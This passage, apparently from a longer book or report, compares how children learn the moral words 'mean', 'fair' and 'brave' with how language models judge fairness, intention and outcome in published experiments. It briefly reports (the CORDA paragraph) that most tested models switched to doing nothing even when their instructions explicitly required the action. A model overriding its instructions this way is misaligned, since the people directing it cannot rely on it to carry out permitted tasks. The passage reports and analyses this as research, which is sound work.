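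All age groups mostly expected nice characters to be nice throughout their lives, but they disagreed more about mean characters. Four- to seven-year-olds expected mean characters to be mean at other ages in only about half of their judgments, while older children and adults did so more often. The younger children also expected mean characters to become nicer as adults. Adults also expected mean people to become nicer, but only a little. *Valence Effects in Reasoning About Evaluative Traits* (Heyman and Giles, 2004) likewise reports that participants of all ages thought good traits more stable than bad ones.

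Kramer and colleagues also measured inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a first response, by asking participants to say "sad" when they saw a happy face and "happy" when they saw a sad one. Participants who were faster and made fewer mistakes were more likely to expect mean characters to stay mean, even after the researchers accounted for age and verbal memory. There was no such link for nice characters, which makes it less likely that people with good control were just more consistent in all their answers. The results fit the idea that a hopeful answer comes to mind first and that some people are better at holding it back. But age, memory and inhibitory control together explained only 12% of the variation in answers about mean characters, and a correlation can't show that inhibitory control caused the difference.

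If the explanation is right, better control has opposite effects on how children use two moral words. It might help a child excuse an accident, because she can hold back her reaction to the broken mirror, and lead her to judge a mean child more harshly, because she can hold back her optimism. A general increase in leniency or severity couldn't explain both changes.

A child can believe that people improve and still use "mean" correctly, since two speakers can agree on who is mean today and disagree about who will be mean in twenty years. But if she thinks that meanness always passes, she is using "mean" more like "naughty", to describe how someone is behaving at the moment.

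### Mean people and meaner people

Adults also treat meanness as a matter of degree. Mia may be meaner than Ben without being a mean person, and one mean person may be much meaner than another. Gonzalez, Zosuls and Ruble (2010), in *Traits as Dimensions or Categories*, tested whether children aged four, five and seven understand this, and compared them with adults. Participants guessed what a character would like. The character looked like one person and shared a trait with another, so participants could base their guess on either appearance or the trait.

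When the researchers presented traits as matters of degree, the youngest children relied on them less, and this reliance increased with age. In a second study, four-year-olds used traits presented this way more often when the characters' appearance provided little information. So they can reason about degrees of a trait to some extent, but they easily fall back on appearance.

This could affect the results for "mean". If a four-year-old thinks mean people are a separate kind of person, one stolen snack might not convince her that Billy is one, though she might still agree that he was a bit mean on Tuesday. But treating traits as categories can't explain the whole positivity bias, because nice people would also be a separate kind, and one shared toy is enough for children to call someone nice.

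### What children hear from their parents

Parents give children practice with trait words even when there is no behaviour to describe. In *Parents reinforce the formation of first impressions in conversation with their children*, Eggleston, McCall and colleagues (2021) gave 24 parents and their five- or six-year-olds a picture book of four computer-generated faces and asked them to talk about each one. A second study used photographs of real people. In both, about 13% of the conversation concerned the characters' traits, as when one parent asked, "Has he got a friendly face or a mean face?"

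When children offered an opinion about someone's character, parents agreed with it or repeated it about 40% of the time. In a questionnaire, the same parents mostly disapproved of judging people by their appearance. Looking at a book of faces encourages such talk, and the researchers didn't measure whether it changed how the children used the words later. But the study shows children applying "mean" without knowing of any act, motive or outcome, unlike in the carefully constructed stories used in the experiments.

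Some of this talk may still teach children what a trait is. One parent asked why a man in the book might be kind, and the child replied that he might share toys. The child connected "kind" with what the man would do, a connection that four-year-olds often failed to make about Billy.

Parents may also contribute to the positivity bias. Boseovski's review cites evidence that, at least in Western cultures, mothers tend to attribute their children's good behaviour to personality rather than circumstances. Parents are also less likely to see misbehaviour as deliberate in a preschooler than in an older child. A three-year-old may be told that she is kind when she hands over a biscuit and that she is tired when she snatches it back. If adults talk to her this way, she has good reason to think that one good act is enough to call someone "nice" but one bad act isn't enough to call them "mean".

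Boseovski also discusses an evolutionary explanation, that optimism helps young children keep trying at things they do badly. If so, the bias should appear in many cultures, and some evidence from outside the West fits this, since Japanese five- and six-year-olds also expect bad traits to improve. The two explanations are compatible, because parents could strengthen a tendency that children already have. To measure the parents' influence, researchers would need to record which words parents use after a single kind or unkind act, and whether their children then require as much evidence as the parents do.

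## "Fair" and "brave": standards that change with age

Even after children learn that "mean" depends on motive, they can't tell from motive alone whether something is unfair. A teacher who wants every pupil to be happy can still divide a sheet of stickers unfairly. To judge the division, a child needs a standard for what each pupil was due, and children's standards change as they grow up. Their standard for "brave" also changes. Many five-year-olds think a brave person isn't afraid, whereas most ten-year-olds think a brave person is afraid and acts anyway.

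### Three ways to divide ten stickers

Suppose Mia, Ben and Tom pick up blocks from the classroom floor, and their teacher gives them ten stickers as a reward. Mia picks up 25 blocks, Ben 15 and Tom 10. Mia already has four stickers, Ben has one and Tom has none. They could divide the ten stickers equally, by merit (how much each child contributed) or by need (how little each child has).

| Standard | Mia | Ben | Tom |
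|---|---|---|---|
| Equality: the same number each, with one left over | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Merit: one sticker for every five blocks | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Need: everyone ends up owning five | 1 | 4 | 5 |

An adult could defend different standards of fairness in different cases. We pay fruit pickers by merit, cut a birthday cake equally and hand out winter coats by need. So a child who divides stickers differently from the researcher has not necessarily misused "fair". She makes an error only if competent adults around her would agree that her standard doesn't suit the case, or if she switches standards to get more for herself.

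### From equal shares to merit

Early researchers thought that children went through stages. When judging made-up stories, the youngest children reasoned from self-interest, older children insisted on strict equality, and the oldest considered merit and need. Rottman, Zizik and colleagues (2020) review this work in *The moral, or the story?* and agree that children generally move from equality towards merit, most clearly in late childhood or early adolescence. On this account, a five-year-old would give Mia, Ben and Tom three stickers each, and a twelve-year-old would give them five, three and two.

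The order is not fixed, though. Children of three or four can already reward merit in some tasks, and older children switch between merit and equality depending on the situation. Preschoolers usually divide a reward evenly if they can, even if that means throwing one item away. But when a reward can't be divided equally, three-year-olds prefer to give the larger part to the harder worker, according to a review of earlier studies in *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015). So a preschooler who throws away the tenth sticker might still choose Mia if one child had to get it.

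Adults can also change a child's standard quickly. Rottman and colleagues had children aged six to eight divide prizes between two other children, one of whom had done more work. The researchers then argued for whichever standard the child hadn't used, and gave the child a similar task. Stories about beavers dividing wood made no difference, but a brief direct statement from an adult did. In another experiment, a storybook about a situation much like the task and a longer talk with the same content both worked, and their effects lasted several weeks. Some children may just have done what they thought the adult wanted. Even so, if children couldn't favour merit until their reasoning matured, we wouldn't expect a few minutes of persuasion to have this effect.

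Researchers have mostly compared merit with equality, so there is less evidence about need. It is therefore hard to say when children would think it fair to give Tom five stickers even though he did the least work.

### The same game in three societies

Schäfer and colleagues tested whether children everywhere come to reward merit. They studied 155 children aged four to eleven: 56 from a German suburb, 45 from a Haiǁom community in Namibia and 54 from a Samburu community in Kenya. The Haiǁom traditionally live by foraging and discourage anyone from accumulating wealth or status. The Samburu traditionally live by herding, and their elders control most of the wealth and make many decisions.

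Pairs of children who knew each other fished for cubes with magnetic rods. The researchers controlled how many each child caught by secretly making some cubes less magnetic. In one version, each child caught six. In a second, one child caught nine and the other caught three. In a third, the experimenter fished out all 12 cubes herself and gave one child nine and the other three. Each pair then received 12 treats in a tube, one for each cube, and the experimenter left the room while the children shared them out.

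| | Germany | Haiǁom | Samburu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs who split the treats evenly after catching six cubes each | 24 of 26 | 14 of 21 | 6 of 27 |
| Median number of treats for a child who caught nine of the 12 cubes | 9 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Pairs who split evenly when the cubes were a gift | 68% | 38% | 35% |

In about half of the German pairs, the child who had caught nine cubes took exactly nine treats. Haiǁom children also gave more to the child who had caught more, but usually only one treat more than half. Among the Samburu, catching more cubes did not affect who got the larger share. When the cubes were a gift, the child with nine cubes did not reliably get more treats in any group, so the German and Haiǁom children were rewarding work and not just matching treats to cubes.

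Schäfer and colleagues suggest that dividing strictly by merit suits societies where people often deal with strangers and may have no later chance to even things out. Haiǁom children grow up where sharing is expected and large inequalities are unwelcome. This explanation is plausible, but the three communities differ in too many ways for the comparison to test it. The Samburu result is also hard to interpret as a standard of fairness, because the children's shares were very unequal but followed no visible rule. The researchers think these children may have had little practice at dividing things without an adult.

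The study only partly supports a shift with age. Across the three groups, older pairs divided more equally after equal work and more unequally after unequal work. But among the German and Haiǁom pairs, the child who had caught more did not reliably get a larger share in older pairs than in younger ones.

The difference between seven treats and nine is the important result for a comparison with language models. A Haiǁom child who takes seven would look like a slow learner if judged by the standard of German adults, though she may have learned her own community's standard.

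### Stating a rule and breaking it

In another kind of task, children have something to lose. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won’t*, gave 102 children aged three to eight four scented stickers each at a museum in Boston. Some children could give any number to a child who would come later, and then said how many a previous child should have left for them. The rest only imagined sharing, and said how many they should give. In a second study, 59 other children predicted how many they would give. The table shows the averages.

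| Age | Actually gave | "I should give" | "Another child should give me" | "I would give" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 2.40 | 0.94 |
| 5–6 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 2.35 | 1.37 |
| 7–8 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.09 |

Children of every age thought that they and others should give about half, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds came close to doing so. Seventy percent of the three- and four-year-olds gave less than they thought another child should give, compared with 24% of the oldest group.

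Smith and colleagues considered three explanations, and their results supported none of them. The three- and four-year-olds guessed that a previous child had left them nearly three of the four stickers, so they did not seem to expect others to be stingy. The younger children predicted that they would keep most of the stickers, so they did not seem to be planning to share and then giving in to temptation. Self-control did not explain the change either. Children who were better at saying "night" when they saw a sun shared slightly more, but this link disappeared once the researchers took age into account.

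The remaining explanation is that children know the rule early and give it more weight as they get older. Among children whose reasons could be classified, 20% of the youngest and 81% of the oldest mentioned fairness or kindness when explaining what they had actually given. Statistically, this change in reasons accounted for the whole increase in sharing with age. But the researchers asked for reasons after the children had shared, and a child who had kept all four stickers could not plausibly give "then it will be equal" as her reason. The reasons and the choices were so closely related (a standardised coefficient of 0.96) that the reasons may mostly describe the choices.

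The comparison also depends on small, separate groups. Only 11 three- and four-year-olds had the chance to share real stickers, and a different group of children said how much they themselves should give.

### Does "not fair" at first mean "I got less"?

A four-year-old who says "not fair" may just be complaining about getting less, or may mean that the shares weren't equal. Suppose a teacher divides stickers by merit, and Tom gets two while Mia gets five. Tom would say "not fair" in either sense, so to tell the meanings apart, we need to ask Mia. If she thinks that only equal shares are fair, she should object to getting more than Tom. If she uses "not fair" to mean "I got less", she should be satisfied. We could also ask a child who isn't getting any stickers.

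Some of this evidence counts against the selfish meaning. Smith and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which three-year-olds in most cultures divided things equally between two dolls but kept more for themselves when they were one of the recipients. The three-year-olds in Boston said they should give away almost half of their own stickers, even though they would have been better off keeping them all. Three-year-olds must therefore have some idea of equal sharing that doesn't depend on what they get.

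When the youngest children explained why another child should share with them, more than half of their classifiable reasons were about what someone wanted, such as "I want to have stickers". When they explained why they themselves should share, 90% mentioned fairness or kindness. The difference was not statistically reliable, but it suggests that a child can want an equal share for selfish reasons and still know the rule.

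None of this evidence directly tests how children understand the word "fair". Smith and colleagues asked what children should give, and Schäfer and colleagues watched what they did. A child may also understand "unfair" but use it mainly when she loses out. The transcripts of family talk, in which children said "it's not fair" more often than "it's fair", can't distinguish her from a child who misunderstands the word. Asking Mia whether it is fair that she got five, and whether it is fair for Ben to get five for the same amount of work, could distinguish the two. If she says yes for herself and no for Ben, her understanding of "fair" is self-serving, or at least her use of it is.

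### Do models change their verdict with the person?

A language model might judge the same claim differently depending on who makes it, even though it gets no stickers and so can't be self-serving in quite this way. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) tested this with 550 sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." The source dataset labels half of them fair and half unfair, such as a child's claim to deserve a pet because he is not responsible. The researchers wrote 26 more versions of each sentence, changing only the pronoun, a name or a phrase such as "as a woman". Nine models labelled all 14,850 sentences "fair" or "unfair".

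The best model, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, agreed with the dataset 76% of the time and the worst 53%, little better than guessing. Most models were better at recognising fair claims than unfair ones. The person in the sentence also mattered:

- Most models were readiest to say "fair" when the sentence was about "he", "she" or "they", and least ready when it was about "you". The gap between these was 36 percentage points in one small Llama model.
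- Every model called claims about women fair more often than the same claims about men, by between 2 and 14 points.
- Most models favoured non-binary people over both. For GPT-4o Mini, the difference was 5 points compared with women and 10 compared with men.

The wording may explain part of the gender difference. "I, as a man, deserve a raise because I work hard" can sound as though the speaker thinks men deserve more, which would be a good reason to call it unfair. This can't explain a difference between plain "he" and "she", but the overall figures combine both kinds of sentence. Fernandes and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that text about non-binary people often discusses equality and that text addressed to "you" is often a warning or a rebuke.

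A self-serving child and these models make a similar mistake, because both let something irrelevant about a person affect whether they judge a claim to be fair. The child favours herself, but the models didn't favour the person talking to them. If they had been flattering that person, they would presumably have been most generous to "I", and they weren't. Their errors seem to follow associations between words, though someone would have to alter the training text to show that.

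### Is it fair to refuse treatment because of past behaviour?

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) examines a harder case, on which adults disagree. Two patients need the same kidney. One has never done anything to harm their health, while the other used to drink heavily, take drugs or smoke but has stopped. The researchers gave 12 models the questions that people had answered in an earlier study. They tested seven of the models both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, for a total of 19 configurations.

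| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is responsible for the harmful behaviour (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Give the kidney to the patient without the bad habit | 67.6% | 9.4% with thinking, 24.7% without |
| It is unfair to decide by the behaviour (1–7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |

The first row includes patients who had continued the behaviour and some with a poor diet. Models agreed almost exactly with people about who was responsible for the behaviour, but most models then preferred to choose a patient at random. In most cases where a thinking model rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random, its written reasoning mentioned the responsibility but gave fairness or equal treatment as the reason to disregard it.

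The models' choice of an equal chance differs from a preschooler's preference for equal shares. A kidney can't be divided, and when a reward couldn't be divided equally, even three-year-olds gave more to the harder worker. The cases also differ morally, because refusing a smoker a kidney does far more harm than refusing an idle child a sticker. Many doctors would agree with the models. People's average of 3.9 is close to the middle of the scale, so adults have no agreed answer that would make 5.6 an error.

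Models without thinking gave some weight to what patients deserved. They chose the patient without the bad habit 37.4% of the time when the other patient had known the risk, but only 12.6% of the time when the other patient could not have known. People's answers depended much less on what the patient knew.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that the preference for equal treatment isn't just a product of post-training, because the models call the alternative unfair and choose randomly at least as often when they think for longer. I don't find this argument very convincing, since post-training that rewards equal treatment could also teach a model to call unequal treatment unfair. Comparing the same models before and after post-training would be a better test.

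In the Boston sticker study, children stated a rule and then broke it to their own advantage. The models did not do this in either study. Their use of "unfair" matched their choices in the kidney study, and although they were inconsistent in the pronoun study, they had nothing to gain by it.

### What makes an act brave?

At least four conditions might be part of what "brave" means: the person faces a risk, feels fear, chooses to act knowing the risk, and has a worthy aim. Three imaginary people each meet a different combination of these conditions.

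| | Risk? | Fear? | Knowing choice? | Worthy aim? | Would adults say "brave"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert climbs a cliff for fun and feels no fear | Yes, but less than for a beginner | No | Yes | Arguable | Disputed |
| A weak swimmer is terrified but jumps into a river to save a child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A frightened thief crosses a high roof to steal a painting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |

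The thief is the hardest case. Elstein and Hurka argue that a courageous person accepts harm for the sake of something good enough to justify it, so on their analysis the thief is not courageous. Someone who thinks courage is only mastering fear would call him brave but wish he had put his bravery to better use. Calling him "daring" avoids the disagreement because it is weaker praise.

In *Die Konstruktion mentaler Begriffe am Beispiel des Begriffs Mut*, Szagun (1990) interviewed 199 German children and teenagers aged about five to sixteen. Based on earlier interviews with adults, she took courage to involve overcoming fear and knowingly taking a risk, and she examined how children's understanding of these conditions develops. Some questions compared two children, for example a frightened child and an unafraid child who both jump from a three-metre diving board. The table shows how many participants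 gave the more adult answer. The first three groups had average ages of about 6, 7½ and 9½.

| Answer | Kindergarten | Grades 1–2 | Grades 3–4 | Grade 5 and older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear: the frightened diver is braver | 44% | 71% | 90% | 98% |
| Risk: a beginner who climbs a tree is braver than a good climber | 26% | 40% | 56% | 81% |
| Choice: a child who slaps a bigger child in sudden anger isn't being brave | 12% | 30% | 44% | 67% |
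| Choice: knowing the risk matters | Not asked | Not asked | 38% | 80% |
| Aim: doing something dangerous is brave only if it has a point | Not asked | 35% (grade 2 only) | 62% | 89% |

The youngest children mostly judged bravery by skill. Of these children, 63% thought the braver child was the one who could climb well, and about three-quarters thought boys were braver than girls, usually because boys were stronger. By grade 5, only 12% still favoured boys. The younger children's view is a kind of gender bias, but it follows from their idea that being brave means being able to do dangerous physical things, which makes strength relevant.

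Szagun concludes that children first understand that courage involves overcoming fear, then that what counts as a risk depends on the person taking it and that the risk needs a purpose, and finally that the person must take it knowingly. By about 11, they use the word much as adults do. The order of these steps is less certain than the general trend, because the questions weren't equally difficult. For example, asking whether the child who slapped someone was brave or angry may suggest that nobody can be both.

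Some kindergartners may also have misunderstood the diving story, since they often found it hard to see why a frightened child would jump. Like Ivy with the biscuits, they may have understood the word but not what the person was thinking or feeling. But they can't all have been confused, since 44% already chose the frightened diver.

Younger and older children would therefore probably judge our three people differently. A kindergartner might admire the climber most, because he is skilled and unafraid. By age nine or ten, most children would probably choose the swimmer. How children would judge the thief is harder to predict. Older children told Szagun that danger had to have a point, such as saving a life or fighting for something just, and contrasted this with recklessness and showing off. The thief takes a risk for a bad purpose, and none of Szagun's main questions included a case like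 that.

### How good is the evidence on "brave"?

This section draws on far less research on "brave" than on "fair". Szagun's kindergarten group had only 22 children, all from one German city, and they judged the German word *mutig*. She gave no percentages for adults, so her figures compare younger children with older ones but not with adults. She also mostly asked who was braver, and a child who thinks the unafraid diver is braver may still call the frightened one brave.

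A later study, *Children's and Adults' Understanding of the Feeling Experience of Courage* (Szagun and Schäuble, 1997), supports the general trend. The participants were 20 six-year-olds, 20 nine-year-olds, 20 fourteen-year-olds and 20 adults. The six-year-olds described courage as a feeling that matches what the person does. Older participants increasingly described a mixture of feelings, above all fear and overcoming it. Children thought mainly of physical risks, whereas older participants thought of psychological ones. However, the younger children were interviewed and the teenagers and adults filled in a questionnaire, so the method could have contributed to the difference.

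In a study described in a later section, language models rated a whistleblower as courageous. But whistleblowers usually face a risk, feel some fear, know what they are doing and have a worthy aim, so a high rating can't show which of these the model relied on. A better test would change one condition of the swimmer's story at a time: she is an Olympic champion, she feels no fear, she falls in by accident, or she jumps in to steal a floating purse. A model that mainly associates "brave" with danger and rescue would probably still call the champion brave, though many adults might too.

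## How language models judge intention and outcome

One way to compare language models with children is to give a model the experiments that psychologists designed for children. Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues did this in *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) with LaMDA, a Google model that newer ones have long since surpassed. They rewrote twelve well-known experiments as text, ran each one ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 5. A 5 meant that every answer was right, as a child's would be, and a 3 meant that between half and three-quarters were. LaMDA scored 0 if its answer was irrelevant or if it failed a control question, which checks that the participant has followed the story. In early trials, LaMDA cited the published papers in its answers, so the researchers changed the names, objects and invented words in the experiments.

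| Area | What one of the tasks requires | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Social and moral understanding | Preferring someone who helps to someone who gets in the way | 4.33 |
| Perception | Knowing that a car still exists behind a curtain | 2.91 |
| Theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) | Saying where a girl thinks her toy is after someone has moved it | 2.86 |
| Causal reasoning | Working out which objects make a machine play music | 1.34 |

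Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the core of social and moral understanding can be learned from language, but that causal reasoning requires exploring the physical world. They also conclude that LaMDA didn't follow the path of human development. It scored 1.64 on a counting task that five-month-olds pass but 3.74 on a false-belief task for four- and five-year-olds, so its scores don't match any single age.

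### Moral success without success on beliefs

The score of 4.33 comes from only two experiments. In the first, LaMDA read about one character who helped someone and another who hindered them, and always preferred the helper. Infants in the original study had to recognise helping from what they saw, but a writer describing such a scene almost has to say who helped, and "help" is a word of praise in most of the text a model learns from.

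The second experiment tested whether LaMDA would offer help to someone who had dropped something. It scored 4.28 in one version and 3.62 in another, and sometimes offered help even when the person had dropped the object on purpose. Children in the original study distinguished between accidental and deliberate drops. So LaMDA did worse on the moral task that depended on the person's intention.

The theory-of-mind average also depends on the choice of tasks. LaMDA scored 3.74 and 3.66 on the two standard false-belief tasks, about the same as on the harder version of the dropped object. Its scores on four altered versions, between 2.1 and 2.78, lowered the average. In one of these, the container is transparent, so the character can see what is inside and has no false belief. The moral tasks had no such altered versions, and LaMDA might have scored lower on those too.

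Still, a model could succeed on some moral tasks, such as preferring a helper, without understanding beliefs. It would need to understand them to excuse Maja, who killed the flowers because someone had put the wrong fertiliser in the box. A model that couldn't work out what Maja believed might still excuse Kathrin, since the story states that she tripped. We would expect such a model to do well when a story states the intention and badly when the model has to infer it from what the character knows.

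Newer models pass many explicit tests of false belief, but *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a study of how models attribute motives, warns that passing them doesn't guarantee human-like inferences about what people think.

### Harm as a means and as a side effect

Stories for adults can test finer distinctions. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used GPT-4 to write 50 scenarios, each in eight versions. In one, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but residents will lose the use of it for a while. The versions differ in three ways:

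- The loss is either a means to the improvement or a side effect of it.
- The loss is either avoidable or certain to happen anyway, because the city has ordered construction.
- Noor either renovates the park herself or fails to stop a colleague from doing so.

The researchers gave ten of the scenarios to 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and asked each to rate whether the action was morally permissible and whether the agent had intended the harm. People and both models rated the harm as less permissible and more intentional when it was a means to the agent's goal, and also when it was avoidable. Whether the agent acted or failed to intervene made no clear difference to the ratings of people or models.

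The effects were small even in people, and GPT-4 was judging stories it had written. It couldn't reliably distinguish means from side effects when writing them, so the researchers had to check that part. The two models' ratings of permissibility were more closely correlated (0.63) than their ratings of intention (0.30). Models can therefore largely agree on whether an act is acceptable while disagreeing about what the person meant to do, and a test of acceptability alone would miss that disagreement.

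A newer benchmark, *CORDA* (2026), asks models what they would do themselves. When saving more people required pushing a bystander, nine of ten models switched to doing nothing in more than half of the runs, although the outcome was the same as in the version without a push. They did so even when their instructions explicitly required the push. The researchers attribute this to safety training, in which developers discourage a model from giving answers that sound harmful. A model trained this way might refuse to push anyone but still judge someone who did push much as people would, so these choices are weak evidence of how it judges others.

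### Is a side effect intentional?

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe published a story about a company chairman who approves a new programme. He knows it will harm the environment but says he doesn't care and only wants profit. In a second version, the programme will help the environment, and he cares just as little. Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. This difference is called the Knobe effect.

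Almeida and colleagues repeated eight experiments with models, including the one that used this story. They collected about 100 answers from each model, divided between the story's two versions. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always called the harm intentional and never called the benefit intentional. Llama 2 also called the harm intentional more often than the benefit, but the difference was smaller.

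Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the Knobe effect is a mistake. Some think a moral reaction interferes with a purely factual judgment, while Knobe argues that moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily understand intentional action. If misusing a word means using it differently from competent adults, a model that shows the effect isn't misusing "intentionally". But the models' answers were too uniform to match people's, since nearly one in five people didn't think the harm was intentional.

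The effect also complicates experiments like those on "naughty", because a moral judgment may already influence the answer to a control question about whether a character meant to do harm. With models, it would be safer to ask instead what the character wanted or expected to happen.

### Where the Knobe effect comes from in a model

Pretraining and post-training could each produce the effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compares models before and after post-training, which it calls finetuning. The study used 80 short stories, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. Each model rated each story 283 times, scoring how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10.

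The table shows how much higher the average rating was for bad side effects than for good ones. In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the stories, and the difference was 3.15.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | After patching the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 | Not reported |

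Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the Knobe effect in these models mainly comes from post-training. They suggest that pretraining text contains the asymmetry, but that models show it consistently only after post-training has taught them to give answers people prefer.

A simpler explanation for the small differences before post-training is that the models' ratings may barely depend on the story, because a model fresh from pretraining continues text and has had little practice at answering questions. The pretrained Llama model's average ratings of 5.59 and 5.35 would fit this explanation. To rule it out, the researchers could have added stories in which someone clearly does harm on purpose or clearly by accident. If the pretrained models rated the two kinds very differently but still showed no Knobe effect, the conclusion would be much stronger.

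To find where the effect arises, Raimondi and colleagues used a method called patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. The method has three steps:

1. Run a story through the pretrained model and save the activations at one layer.
2. Insert them at the same layer of the post-trained model, in place of its own.
3. Let the remaining layers of the post-trained model produce a rating.

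They repeated this for every layer. The Knobe effect almost disappeared when they used the best layer, and they concluded that a few of the model's middle and later layers are responsible for it.

This patching is less precise than it sounds, because activations at layer 15 contain the results of all the layers before it. Replacing them discards everything that post-training changed up to that point, so the patched model is in effect the first part of the pretrained model joined to the last part of the post-trained one. Raimondi and colleagues report that average performance on general tests stayed about the same, but Mistral's average combines a gain of six percentage points on one test with a loss of ten on another. On three of the four tests, the patched model scored closer to the pretrained model than to the post-trained one, which suggests that patching undid a good deal of post-training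 along with the Knobe effect.

It is also unclear what the affected layers respond to. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) points out that a component that changes a model's moral answers could be responding to moral content, to any judgment about how people ought to behave, or just to a particular word. Here, the layers could be responding to words like "kill", which appear only in the stories with bad side effects.

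### Knowing how things turned out

Suppose two friends drive home equally drunk, and one of them hits a pedestrian. People tend to judge that driver more harshly, partly because of hindsight bias. Once they know about the accident, they think it was more likely all along. The case resembles that of the two nannies, except that the outcome also changes how people judge the risk.

Almeida and colleagues repeated two experiments on this bias. In the first, participants estimated the risk of a bad outcome and then learned whether it had happened. They then estimated the risk again and rated how reckless, negligent, blameworthy and deserving of punishment the person was. People who learned that the bad outcome had happened gave higher ratings on everything except recklessness. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the outcome affected all the ratings, and more strongly than it did for people. Gemini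 Pro gave too few usable answers to say much about it.

The researchers measured the strength of the effect by dividing the difference between two average ratings by how much individual ratings varied. The largest effect in people was 0.83, while the effects in those three models ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. The models' ratings varied only about half as much as people's, so the same difference in average ratings would give an effect roughly twice as large in the models. That probably explains some of the gap, but not all.

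In the second experiment, participants saw both outcomes before judging. People gave similar ratings of risk, recklessness and negligence for both outcomes, but still assigned more blame and punishment for the bad one. GPT-4 did the same. In Llama 2, the effect of the outcome grew on almost every question. In Claude 2.1, it shrank for recklessness and negligence but grew for blame and punishment.

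A language model can give outcomes more weight than adults do, as four-year-olds do when they call a boy naughty for accidentally breaking a mirror. The same model can come much closer to adults' judgments when it can compare two cases, so whether GPT-4 seems childlike depends on the experiment.

Another of the eight experiments shows that a model can match people overall and still get an important case wrong. Suzy has to be in a room at nine o'clock and Billy is forbidden to be there, but both turn up and a motion detector goes off. If the detector needs two people, people see Billy as more of a cause than they would if he had been allowed in. If one person is enough, they see him as less of a cause, perhaps because Suzy would have set it off anyway.

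Only GPT-4's ratings correlated reliably with people's (0.68). Yet when one person was enough to cause the outcome, GPT-4 rated Billy as more of a cause if he had broken the rule, while people rated him as less of one. Claude 2.1's and Llama 2's ratings differed in the same direction as people's, but not reliably.

None of these experiments includes a failed attempt at harm, so they can't show whether a model would condemn a boy who tries to hit the mirror and misses. The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions of his story, and only the outcome changes in the hindsight experiments.

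### When one word changes the meaning

A model may also match people's answers because its training data contains similar sentences and the usual verdicts on them. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios and people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering only a few words in each, sometimes a single letter.

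The study asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). It also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of the same Llama model trained further on about ten million answers from psychology experiments. The instructions for both people and models said that strange wording was not an error.

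| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sets traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigns to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Takes a shortcut → runs on the course in a marathon in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
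| Helps a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

GPT-4o-mini responded to the change from cats to rats but still rated the traps as unethical. It hardly responded to the other changes in the table. The beard example is especially relevant because the outcome is the same in both versions and only the purpose differs.

Across all 30 scenarios, the average rating changed by 2.20 points for people, 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations between each model's ratings and people's fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original wording to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording.

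Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to similar strings of words rather than to similar meanings. This conclusion fits the two GPT models better than Llama and Centaur, which changed their ratings more than half as much as people did, although often on different scenarios.

The study also used wordings that were chosen because they were expected to mislead models, so the results don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Some of the new sentences are odd enough that people disagreed widely about them. None of the four models was among the strongest when the study appeared. Current models may well take the prisoners' guilt into account, but someone would have to test them on different sentences, because these are now published.

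The models' errors are unlike those of the children in earlier sections. When a four-year-old blames a boy for an accident, we can usually find the reason in the story, such as the broken mirror. But nothing in the marathon story explains why running on the course should be extremely unethical. That judgment seems to come from a different sentence, the one about taking a shortcut.

### When someone else tells the story

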